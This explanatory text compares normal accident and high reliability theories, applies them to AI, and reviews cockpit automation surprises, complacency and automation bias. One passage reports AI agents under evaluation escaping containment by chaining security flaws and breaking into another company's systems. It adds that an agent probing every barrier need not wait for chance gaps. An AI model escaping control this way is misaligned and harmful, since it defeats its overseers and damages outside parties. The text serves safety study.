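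Researchers who want to test Perrow's theory on many plants have to measure complexity without knowing which plants had accidents. Frederick Wolf tried this with 70 American oil refineries, using records from 1993 to 1997. Sammarco explains in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* that Wolf built an index from the number of processing units in a refinery and the pipes and junctions connecting them. Complex, tightly coupled refineries had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous substances.

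This supports Perrow, but less directly than it seems, because such an index also rises with plant size. If every processing unit leaks equally often, a refinery with 20 units will average four times as many leaks as one with 5, even if no two failures ever interact. To show that interactions caused the accidents, researchers would have to look at how each one happened.

Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, also found that a refinery's resources were related to its accidental releases. He suggested that tight coupling can come from managers' budgets as well as from the process itself. A company that cuts spare staff and equipment removes slack even though the chemistry stays the same. This also supports the view that such accidents are avoidable, because managers can loosen the coupling by restoring slack.

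Sammarco wanted a measure that worked for any computerised system. One of his 15 candidates counts the independent paths through a diagram of how the parts depend on each other:

**independent paths = arrows − parts + 2**

A diagram of four parts in a simple chain has three arrows and one path. Adding four arrows among the same parts raises the number of paths to five. In an experiment, 32 people operated simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting system. They found the complex versions less predictable and harder to use, and five of the 15 measures were related to these judgements. The experiment shows that people notice this kind of complexity, but it did not test whether complex systems have more accidents.

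### Whether either theory could be wrong

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons why nobody can refute Perrow's theory. First, a plant with a perfect record might still have an accident tomorrow. Second, whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the investigator draws the system's boundary.

The first problem is that "unavoidable" can reasonably describe an accident somewhere in an industry but is misleading when applied to a single plant. If a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, its chance over 50 years is about 0.5 percent. Among 400 such plants, the chance of at least one accident over the same period is 86 percent. A claim about rates can be tested, and Wolf tried to test whether complex, tightly coupled plants have more accidents than equally well-run simple ones.

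High reliability theory has a similar weakness. If an aircraft carrier has a disaster, the theory's defenders can say that it was never a high reliability organisation. Roberts proposed that an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any organisation still in business would meet that test.

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that Perrow's theory covers very few accidents. Perrow's own classifications support this, since he did not count *Challenger*, Bhopal or Chernobyl as normal accidents, and later excluded Fukushima too in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*. By his own account, most of the disasters that made people take his book seriously were therefore preventable.

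Attempts to combine the two theories have mostly added detail. Scott Snook studied how two American fighter jets shot down two friendly helicopters in clear weather, and traced the mistake through the pilots, their teams and the wider organisation. Perrow admired the result and thought the explanation needed all three levels. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, reports doubts about whether the two sides' basic assumptions differ enough for a real dispute.

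They do differ about what to build. But much of their evidence is compatible, because Perrow compared technologies and the Berkeley group studied how organisations run them. Suppose these were the accident rates:

| Accidents per 1,000 plant-years | Poorly run | Well run |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, loosely coupled | 10 | 2 |
| Complex, tightly coupled | 100 | 20 |

Good management prevents 80 percent of accidents in both rows, as the Berkeley group would hope. But, as Perrow would expect, the well-run complex plants still have twice as many accidents as the badly run simple ones. Whether 20 accidents are acceptable depends on how many people one accident could kill, which is why Perrow wanted to close some plants and keep others.

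### Applying the dispute to AI

In 2018 Matthijs Maas argued that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex and opaque, they interact quickly, and their developers compete and have goals besides safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws remedies from his argument, including making systems easier to interpret, limiting their speed and autonomy, and keeping them out of some important functions. These are Perrow's remedies of simplifying systems and loosening their coupling. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) warns that the two can conflict, because decentralising a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex.

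Others apply lessons from aircraft carriers to AI. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must work as a high reliability organisation. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies similar principles to teams of AI agents. One difficulty is that a dozen copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake, just as one flood can disable every pump in a basement. The dozen people listening to the cable settings on a carrier were less likely to share a mistake because they had different training and stood in different parts of the ship.

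Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, think the more useful lesson is that somebody usually knew about the hazard before a disaster and the organisation did not act. They want AI developers to examine incentives and lines of responsibility as well as models' test scores. In their health care example, a program used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom less had been spent. This case is a little different because the developers were worried about bias but did not see that using past costs would cause it.

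Vaughan's account has a parallel in companies that release one powerful AI model after another without a catastrophe. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that each uneventful release makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. They admit that weaker safety policies and the departures of safety researchers could also come from organisations that are learning. To distinguish the two, they propose looking at when policies change, which should be after new safety evidence if companies are learning and after competitors' releases if they are normalising deviance. Researchers could check this against published policies, although the cause would be unclear if new evidence and a competitor's release came in the same month.

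Barkett and colleagues also cite an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their containment by chaining several security flaws and broke into another company's systems. As in a normal accident, several weaknesses combined, but here the agents combined them, not chance. If three independent barriers each have a gap 1 percent of the time, all three gaps will coincide by chance one time in a million. An agent that keeps trying each barrier until it gets through does not have to wait for that coincidence. Perrow could reassure his readers that normal accidents are rare because so many things have to go wrong together, but this is much less reassuring when part of the system is searching for such a combination.

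## Pilots surprised by their own automation, late 1980s onward

In the 1980s, airlines began flying "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replaced most of the dials and a computer could fly almost the whole route. The computers seldom broke down, but they brought what Perrow called interactive complexity into the cockpit. An automation surprise happens when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect.

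### The flight management system and its modes

A flight management system steers an aircraft along a planned route and controls its altitude and speed. Pilots type the route into a keyboard unit before departure. When air traffic control wants a quick change, pilots usually turn a knob on a separate panel to set the new heading, speed or altitude and press a button to choose how the aircraft should reach it.

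A mode is a setting that determines how an automatic system responds to a given input. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an aircraft on which pilots use one small display to set either the angle or the rate of descent, and 2.5 degrees looks almost the same as 2,500 feet a minute. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who intends that angle but enters it in the rate mode will descend about four times too fast.

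In 1992 an Airbus A320 descended abnormally fast and crashed near Strasbourg. Investigators concluded that the crew had commanded the fast descent unintentionally because they believed a different vertical mode was active (quoted in Rosenkrans, 2008, *Autoflight Audit*).

A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to Boeing research that Rosenkrans cites. Several operate at once because thrust, direction and height each have their own. Short labels on the main flight display show which are active.

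### How a surprise arises

The system can also change modes without a command from the pilots. On the Boeing 737-300, it can happen like this:

1. The pilot selects a mode that holds a fixed rate of climb, and sets the rate too high.
2. The aircraft cannot climb that fast without slowing down, so its speed falls.
3. When the sensors show that the speed has left the permitted range, the computer switches to a mode that protects the speed and lets the rate of climb vary.
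4. A label on the display changes.
5. The rate of climb changes sharply. A pilot who missed the label does not know why.

The switch is a sensible precaution, since the aircraft might otherwise lose too much speed. But the pilot is now wrong about what the aircraft will do next.

Rosenkrans describes a similar case from December 2007. A Boeing 737-700 was turning to a heading that controllers had assigned when it hit turbulence from the aircraft ahead. The steering changed to a mode that did not stop the turn at the selected heading, and neither pilot noticed. The 737 was about 70 degrees off course by the time a controller corrected the pilots.

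Woods and Sarter found in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998) that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the pilots misunderstand how it works, and the displays give weak feedback. Crews usually noticed the problem from the aircraft's movement and seldom from the mode labels on the displays. By then the aircraft might already have passed the altitude where it should have levelled off, leaving the crew less time to correct the problem.

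### Asking pilots what surprised them

In the late 1980s, Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots. About 55 percent of those with more than a year's experience on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20 percent said they did not understand some of its modes or features. Wiener summed up their most common questions as "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

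Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University put the same two statements to pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline:

| | Automation still surprises me | There are modes or features I don't understand |
|---|---|---|
| All 135 pilots | 67% | 45% |
| First glass-cockpit aircraft | 72% | 54% |
| Had flown another glass-cockpit aircraft | 42% | 11% |

Only 15 percent of the 887 pilots who received the questionnaire returned it, and those with an incident to report may have been more likely to reply. The percentages are therefore less useful than the incidents the pilots described.

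In one incident, controllers told a crew to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the pilots did not change the cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. Once the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path.

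The largest group of reports, like this one, concerned the modes used to fly planned climbs and descents. Mode changes that nobody had commanded were the subject of 28 reports, and data that the computer rejected were the subject of 54. Three slightly different versions of the software were in use at the time, and each required a different format for some entries.

### Testing what pilots knew

Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300 and six were finishing their training. Most of them handled routine tasks well, such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. The experimenters also asked about less common situations:

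| Question or task | Pilots who succeeded, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle when abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict both of the main labels that appear during take-off | 5 |
| State the height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave the approach mode on final approach | 3 |

The throttle question matters because below 64 knots the automatic throttle moves the levers forward to take-off power. If a pilot who is trying to stop the aircraft pulls the levers back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, it pushes them forward again. One of the four who answered correctly said he was only following what he thought was the standard procedure.

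Seven pilots did not know how to leave the approach mode. On a real approach, they might have had to leave it immediately to avoid another aircraft.

This experiment measured pilots' knowledge better than it measured what they would do in an emergency. The pilots described the abandoned take-off rather than performing it, and a pilot performing it with a hand on the throttle levers may feel them move. Sarter and Woods had also chosen topics that earlier pilots found difficult, so the scores do not represent pilots' knowledge of the whole system.

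The pilots also seemed to know less than they thought. One commented afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The aircraft offered at least five ways to change altitude, but pilots could complete ordinary flights using the few methods they knew well, so they didn't discover the gaps in their knowledge. In Ashby's terms, a mode adds to the responses available to pilots only if they know how to use it.

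### The Airbus A320

*Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) studied A320 pilots in simulations of complete flights. The pilots still made mode errors and encountered surprises, and they had more opportunities to intervene too late or not at all. Sarter and Woods thought this might be because the A320's systems were more autonomous and more closely connected.

On a simpler machine, an operator who is mistaken about which mode it is in usually does no harm until they press something, but an autonomous machine can carry on with the wrong task while the operator does nothing.

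The 1990 crash of an A320 at Bangalore involved a mode change that the crew did not expect. Selecting a lower altitude did not normally change the mode by itself. But if the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude it was approaching, the same action put it into a descent mode that held the engines at idle and ignored altitude limits entered earlier. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot probably did not realise how close the aircraft was to that altitude, and so had no reason to look for a new mode label. The crew discovered the problem about ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

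### Mode changes that go unnoticed

Boeing's displays briefly drew a green box around a new mode label, but Boeing researchers reported in 2004 that pilots still missed 30 to 40 percent of the changes. In a 1995 simulator experiment that Rosenkrans describes, researchers changed the vertical mode without a command from the pilots, and the display showed each change normally. Eleven of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from their intended path.

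Boeing worked with NASA and the University of Illinois on an eye-tracking study to find out where pilots were looking. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes how 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while the experimenters inserted three false mode labels. Sarter, Randy Mumaw and Christopher Wickens reported in 2007 that the pilots looked at the basic flight instruments far more than at the labels. The pilots often failed to check modes they had just selected, and some looked at a label without working out what it meant for the flight.

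A label is easy to overlook because it is small and does not move. A warning that consists of something disappearing is even easier to miss. In the Los Angeles experiment, Sarter and Woods switched off the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its markers vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display.

### The Nagoya crash

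On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed while landing at Nagoya in Japan, killing 264 people. The crew and the autopilot had been working against each other. The Japanese investigation established roughly this sequence:

1. The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered a lever that puts the aircraft into go-around mode, which abandons the landing and climbs away.
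2. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it. The pilots tried to continue the landing, and they switched on the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode.
3. The first officer pushed the control column forward to lower the nose. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot, set to climb, tilted the whole horizontal tail the other way.
4. The crew disconnected the autopilot, but the tail stayed close to its nose-up limit. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection increased the engine power, which raised the nose further.
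5. The captain took over and decided to abandon the landing. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and fell.

"Mode confusion" describes only part of this. The captain knew that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but the pilots apparently did not know how to get out of it, or that pushing the column would not disconnect the autopilot, unlike on many other aircraft. A year earlier, Sarter and Woods had found a similar gap in knowledge among the pilots who could not say how to leave the approach mode.

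The tail also moved quietly and slowly, so the pilots had little sign that each push was making the aircraft harder to recover. Airbus had already offered airlines a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed firmly in this situation, but the accident aircraft had not received it.

### The reviews of 1996 and 2013

After the Nagoya crash, the FAA formed a team with European regulators and NASA to examine highly automated airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. The team reported in the FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) that it had heard concerns about mode awareness for every aircraft it studied, and had often heard about automation surprising pilots. But it found that these aircraft generally had a better safety record than the previous generation.

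The journalist David Learmount quoted the team's conclusion that pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of what the automation could do and how it behaved. The team did not blame pilots alone for this. Accident reports cited crew error as a major factor in two-thirds to three-quarters of all accidents, yet the industry was cutting its spending on human expertise. Among other things, the team wanted manuals to state when an autopilot will engage, disengage or change modes.

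A joint government and industry committee, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), revisited the subject and produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations. By then the accident rate was at its lowest ever, which the group attributed partly to improved automation.

Mode errors persisted. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, a second-hand summary of the group's findings, reports mode selection errors in 27 percent of the accidents reviewed and manual flying errors in 60 percent. An accident can involve both, and neither figure shows how often the error was the main cause. The group also concluded that better training would help, but that training had not been able to eliminate errors with the flight management system.

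### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two later crashes, both of the Boeing 737 MAX, involved an automated function that had no mode label. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on a single sensor measuring the angle at which air met the aircraft. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual or training.

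On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta repeatedly triggered MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down. The captain raised the nose again more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who could not keep it up. All 189 people on board died.

The previous day, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. With an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. They had not heard of MCAS either, so pilots could save the aircraft without knowing why the tail was moving, but they had to recognise the problem while several other warnings were sounding. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond promptly, but had not tested their responses with all the alerts that a failed sensor could set off.

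After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots what the fault looked like and how to respond. On 10 March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX switched off the motor as instructed, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

The missing information therefore explains more of the first crash than of the second, in which the pilots knew part of the solution but ran out of time and strength. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. Before it returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the nose rises too high, and the FAA required pilots to train for the fault in a simulator.

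### Fewer modes, clearer displays and better training

Boeing designers have proposed a system with only seven modes to cover everything from taxiing to landing. Its labels would describe what the aircraft is doing, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", so pilots would not have to remember the rules behind each mode. This should leave pilots less to learn, but they could still be surprised if one of the modes behaved differently near a target altitude, as at Bangalore. Giving pilots the same unexpected changes on the old and new designs would test whether the new one is better.

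US design rules that took effect in 2006 require manufacturers to pay more attention to confusion about modes. The accompanying guidance suggests that a new label should flash or have a box around it for about ten seconds. This is unlikely to be enough, because pilots missed many changes on displays that already had such a box. The guidance also suggests a sound when the autopilot is working unusually hard or nearing its limits, so that pilots can take over before it disconnects. This is close to what Bainbridge wanted, and pilots can hear it wherever they are looking.

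New designs take decades to replace old aircraft, so Mumaw saw training as the quicker remedy. Courses taught pilots how to operate the automation but little about why it behaved as it did or when to use each mode. Explaining more may not be enough, though. In the Los Angeles experiment, some pilots could describe the automatic throttle correctly afterwards but had not thought to disconnect it when they needed to. Pilots would have to practise using the knowledge in realistic situations, but training managers told Woods and Sarter that they were already short of time.

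Air traffic controllers could also help by making fewer late changes to a flight's route, which would give pilots fewer chances to make a mistake. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, studied 234 surprises that US airline crews reported in 2012. Pilots' own actions triggered 140 of them, and in 73 of those the pilots were trying to follow a controller's instruction.

### Checking mode logic by mathematics

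Engineers can also look for traps before anyone flies the aircraft. They describe the system as a set of states, with rules for moving between them, and a program called a model checker explores every state the system can reach. The engineers might check whether a vertical mode can change without both a pilot's command and a new label. If it can, the program produces a sequence of events that leads to such a change.

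Even a small system has too many combinations to check by hand. Suppose an aircraft has 5 thrust modes, 8 steering modes and 12 vertical modes that can occur in any combination. Those 25 modes make 480 combinations (5 × 8 × 12). If 20 events can happen in each combination, there are 9,600 cases to check, and a sequence of events can pass through many of them.

Researchers from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins used model checking and computer-assisted proofs on a simplified version of a regional jet's system. They reported in 2003 that even a partial analysis found hidden modes, pilot inputs that had no effect, unintended side effects and missing feedback.

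This is good evidence that the method can find traps in a design. It cannot predict how pilots will react to them unless somebody adds a model of what people notice or expect. For example, a labeled mode change passes the check even if a third of pilots would miss it.

### Whether "mode confusion" explains anything

Saying that a crew crashed because of mode confusion can be circular. An investigator may infer the confusion from the pilots' error and then use it to explain the error. In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made this objection to several popular terms in human factors, including complacency and loss of situation awareness.

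The label can also make a design problem look like a personal failing. Designers told Woods and Sarter that the equipment had "performed as designed" and that the pilots had behaved erratically. Woods and Sarter preferred to describe surprises as a breakdown in coordination between people and machines.

In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), De Boer and Dekker tried to test two explanations for these surprises by surveying 200 Dutch airline pilots. They reasoned that if surprises come from trusting the automation too much, a surprise should reduce that trust, and an alarm or a colleague should usually reveal the problem. If pilots instead keep fitting what they see to what they expect until the mismatch becomes too large, they should often discover the problem themselves and need not lose trust. Of the pilots who described a surprise, 59 percent said their trust had not changed, and 89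 percent had noticed the problem themselves.

De Boer and Dekker concluded that the second explanation fitted better. But a pilot who trusts the automation too much can also notice when the aircraft turns the wrong way. Sixty-three percent of the pilots also blamed a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker counted this as a lack of understanding because aircraft systems are so reliable. That is plausible, but nobody checked whether the equipment had failed.

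"Mode confusion" is still a useful term if it leads to a testable claim. The experiments with planted mode changes avoid the circularity because the researchers know, before anything goes wrong, which mode is active, what the display shows and whether the pilot has noticed.

### How often surprises happen

The Dutch pilots each reported about three surprises a year, or roughly one in every 110 flights, since they typically flew 28 flights a month. About 90 percent of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one of the 180 that pilots described damaged an aircraft. De Boer and Dekker estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

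These figures depend on pilots' memories, and pilots cannot report what they never noticed. None of the Dutch pilots said a controller had discovered the problem, but in the American reports controllers noticed 63 percent of the course deviations before the pilots did. The American reports are voluntary, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate, but they do show when surprises tend to happen. More than half came during arrival and approach, when pilots are busiest and have the least altitude to recover.

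Surprises are much rarer than missed mode changes. Suppose a flight has ten mode changes and the pilots miss 35 percent of them. Over 336 flights a year, they would miss about 1,200 changes but have only three surprises. Most missed changes must therefore be harmless, probably because the aircraft still did what the pilots expected. A display that alerted pilots to all ten changes would mostly interrupt them with information they did not need, and they might learn to ignore it, as operators do with false alarms.

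## Inattention and misplaced trust in reliable automation, 1993 onward

A pilot who misses a harmless mode change gets no sign of having missed anything, and neither does someone who skips a check on a machine that is working. So the more reliable the machine, the more often people find that they could have skipped the check.

Researchers describe the results with three terms that are easy to mix up. Suppose a nurse is in charge of an automatic drug pump. **Complacency** would be checking the pump less often than its real failure rate warrants because it has always worked. **Automation bias** would be giving ten times the right dose because the pump recommended it, despite what the patient's chart says, or missing an overdose because the pump gave no warning. The **out-of-the-loop problem** would be needing five minutes after an alarm sounds to work out how much of the drug the patient has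 already had. Complacency and automation bias mostly make people notice a problem late or not at all, whereas the out-of-the-loop problem slows them down even after they know that something is wrong.

### Complacency in the laboratory

Accident investigators wrote about pilot complacency for years before anyone measured it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants did tracking and fuel management tasks by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

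For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 56 or 88 percent. For others, the share switched between 56 and 88 percent every ten minutes. A large difference between the groups appeared after about 20 minutes. People with the constant routine then detected about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the changing one detected about four-fifths.

In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Complacency therefore differs from the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth found in people who had nothing else to do. Complacency appeared when other work competed for attention and the automatic task seemed the safest one to neglect.

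Neville Moray objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Suppose a malfunction stays visible for 10 seconds and a person glances at the gauge every 30 seconds. That person will catch only a third of the malfunctions, but 30 seconds may be a sensible interval if other tasks are more urgent. Before calling someone complacent, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked.

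### When skipping a check is reasonable

How often someone should look depends on who pays for a mistake. Checking is worthwhile when:

**chance of failure × cost of missing it > cost of checking**

Suppose a machine in a hospital pharmacy fills one dose in 1,000 wrongly, and a pharmacist needs one minute to check a dose. If a wrong dose gets through, the pharmacist has to do 120 minutes of paperwork, and the harm to the patient and the hospital is equivalent on average to 10,000 minutes of work.

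Each check takes the pharmacist one minute and saves them an average of 0.12 minutes (120 ÷ 1,000), so skipping it is reasonable from their point of view. But the same check saves ten minutes for the hospital and its patients. The pharmacist can therefore accurately estimate how often the machine fails and still check far too little.

If the machine becomes ten times as reliable, a check saves the hospital and its patients only one minute on average, which is as long as the check takes. It is therefore right to check a more reliable machine somewhat less. Complacency means cutting back too far, and it does the most damage where failures are rare and severe, because people seldom experience the failure that would change their habits.

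### Missed events and wrong advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka also described the experiment in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons as their simulated aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an automatic aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

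Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions about another six:

| Type of event | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with wrong instructions from the aid | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The last figure in the third row follows from the other totals, since students without the aid received no instructions.

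Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the errors.

Yet the aid improved the total score, adding about 11 correct responses on the events it handled well and losing about 6 on the others. The students were right to use it if all mistakes are equally serious, but it did more harm than good if mistakes made when the aid has failed are more than about 1.8 times as serious as the rest.

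In a follow-up with 144 students, two-person crews missed as many unannounced events as people working alone. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to the display reduced these misses. In the version published in 2000, training people about automation bias did reduce the number of wrong instructions they followed, which makes sense because a wrong instruction at least gives a person something to check.

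### Trust that matches reliability

The students thought the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. This underestimate is evidence against the obvious explanation that they trusted the aid too much.

In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See published the most influential account of trust in automation. They defined trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. They distinguished it from reliance, the act of depending on the machine. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and the effort of checking the machine.

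This helps explain Skitka's result. People can leave work to a machine even when they doubt it. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66).

Lee and See wanted trust to be appropriate rather than high. It should match what the machine can do (calibration) and change when the machine's ability changes (resolution). Suppose a car's camera recognises 99 percent of pedestrians by day and 80 percent at night. A driver who always expects 90 percent may be about right on average but trusts the camera too little by day and too much at night. People therefore need to know when the machine is likely to fail, not only how reliable it is overall.

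People learn how far to trust a machine from its past performance, from understanding how it works, and from knowing what its designers intended it to do. Learning from past performance is slow when failures are rare. Lee and See therefore recommended showing people how the automation reaches its results, in a form simple enough to follow.

### Situation awareness

Trust concerns the machine, but to intervene, a person also needs to know what is happening in the situation it is controlling. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided this knowledge, called situation awareness, into three levels. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, she describes them as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.

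One of her examples is the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo and entered "R" in the flight computer. In its database, R was a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned left towards it. The pilots took more than a minute to notice and then spent time working out what the computer was doing. They turned back towards their course but kept descending, and the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 159 people. The pilots knew their altitude but apparently did not know how close it put them to the terrain, which their map display did not show.

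Endsley mainly measures situation awareness by pausing a simulation, hiding the displays and asking participants questions, as Xu and colleagues did with drone pilots. Typical questions are how high the aircraft is, whether it is above its assigned altitude and which aircraft will soon be in conflict. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's records. An easier method is to ask people to rate their own awareness, but Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between the two measures. People often do not know what they have missed, so they cannot be expected to look harder when their awareness is low.

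In 1995 John Flach warned that "loss of situation awareness" could become a circular explanation, as "mode confusion" can. Endsley's review classed poor situation awareness as a major cause of 88 percent of the airline accidents between 1989 and 1992 that involved human error. That figure is open to Flach's objection because nobody had measured what the crews knew before they made their errors.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concept of situation awareness in 2008, arguing that awareness and performance are separate and that researchers can measure each. A pilot may understand a situation perfectly and still fail to save the aircraft, or misunderstand it and save the aircraft by luck. Measuring the two separately answers the charge of circularity for experiments, but not for accident reports. Another objection is that freezing a simulation to question operators tests their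 memory. An operator who cannot recall a pressure reading may know exactly where to find it, and in a real control room that may be enough.

### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem in 1995 with a navigation task. Some people made every decision themselves, while others had an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a decision. Depending on the group, the system only gave advice, acted with the person's approval, acted unless the person vetoed it, or acted alone. Then the system failed, and everybody had to decide without it.

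People who had been working under full automation took longer to make decisions themselves than people who had worked by hand, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. The loss of awareness was smaller under intermediate levels of automation that kept the person involved. People under automation still remembered the basic facts on the display, but they understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris therefore blamed passive processing more than inattention. A person who watches somebody else choose a route doesn't have to compare the alternatives, so they understand less when they have to choose for themselves again.

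*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared a wider range of arrangements in a later experiment with 30 people. In normal operation, automation helped most when it carried out decisions that people had made. Performance got worse when the computer helped choose a strategy. After a breakdown, people who had lined up tasks in advance for the computer recovered most slowly. They had made the decisions themselves but had then stopped following events closely.

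### The trade-off and its critics

By 2014 there were enough experiments to combine. Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 that compared different amounts of automation, counting automation as greater if it did more within a task or took over later stages, such as choosing an action. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and measured how closely more automation went with better results, on a scale from −1 to 1:

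| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine work but made people worse at taking over when the automation failed. Researchers called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall.

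The evidence on breakdowns came from only nine experiments. Five found the expected harm, three found almost no relationship and one found the opposite. Onnasch and colleagues also reported that the harm was much greater when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with an average correlation of −0.90. But only two of the six experiments that included this change had measured performance after a breakdown, so that figure is much less reliable than it looks. The finding is still plausible because it fits what Endsley and Kiris found about passive processing.

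Jamieson and Skraaning criticised this review for relying mostly on studies of students. One of the few exceptions, a study of air traffic controllers, found that automation had no effect on any of the measures. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), they also found no trade-off in their own simulator test with licensed nuclear operators.

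Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argued that the experiment used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, measured situation awareness poorly and may have had too few participants to detect an effect.

A small experiment that finds no lumberjack effect in licensed nuclear operators cannot show that the effect is absent, and licensed crews are too scarce for large experiments. But people who want to apply the effect to nuclear plants need evidence from nuclear plants, and most of their evidence comes from students. Experienced operators may avoid the effect because they know how to keep themselves informed, or because they work in crews with other sources of information. The trade-off is well supported for one person who has recently learned a task, and most driving with automation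 is closer to that situation than to work in a control room.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over, was alone in the driver's seat. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), it happened roughly like this:

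| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software classed her as a vehicle, then repeatedly changed its classification and failed to predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised that a collision was imminent, but a one-second delay, meant to prevent braking for false alarms, held back the response |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looked up |
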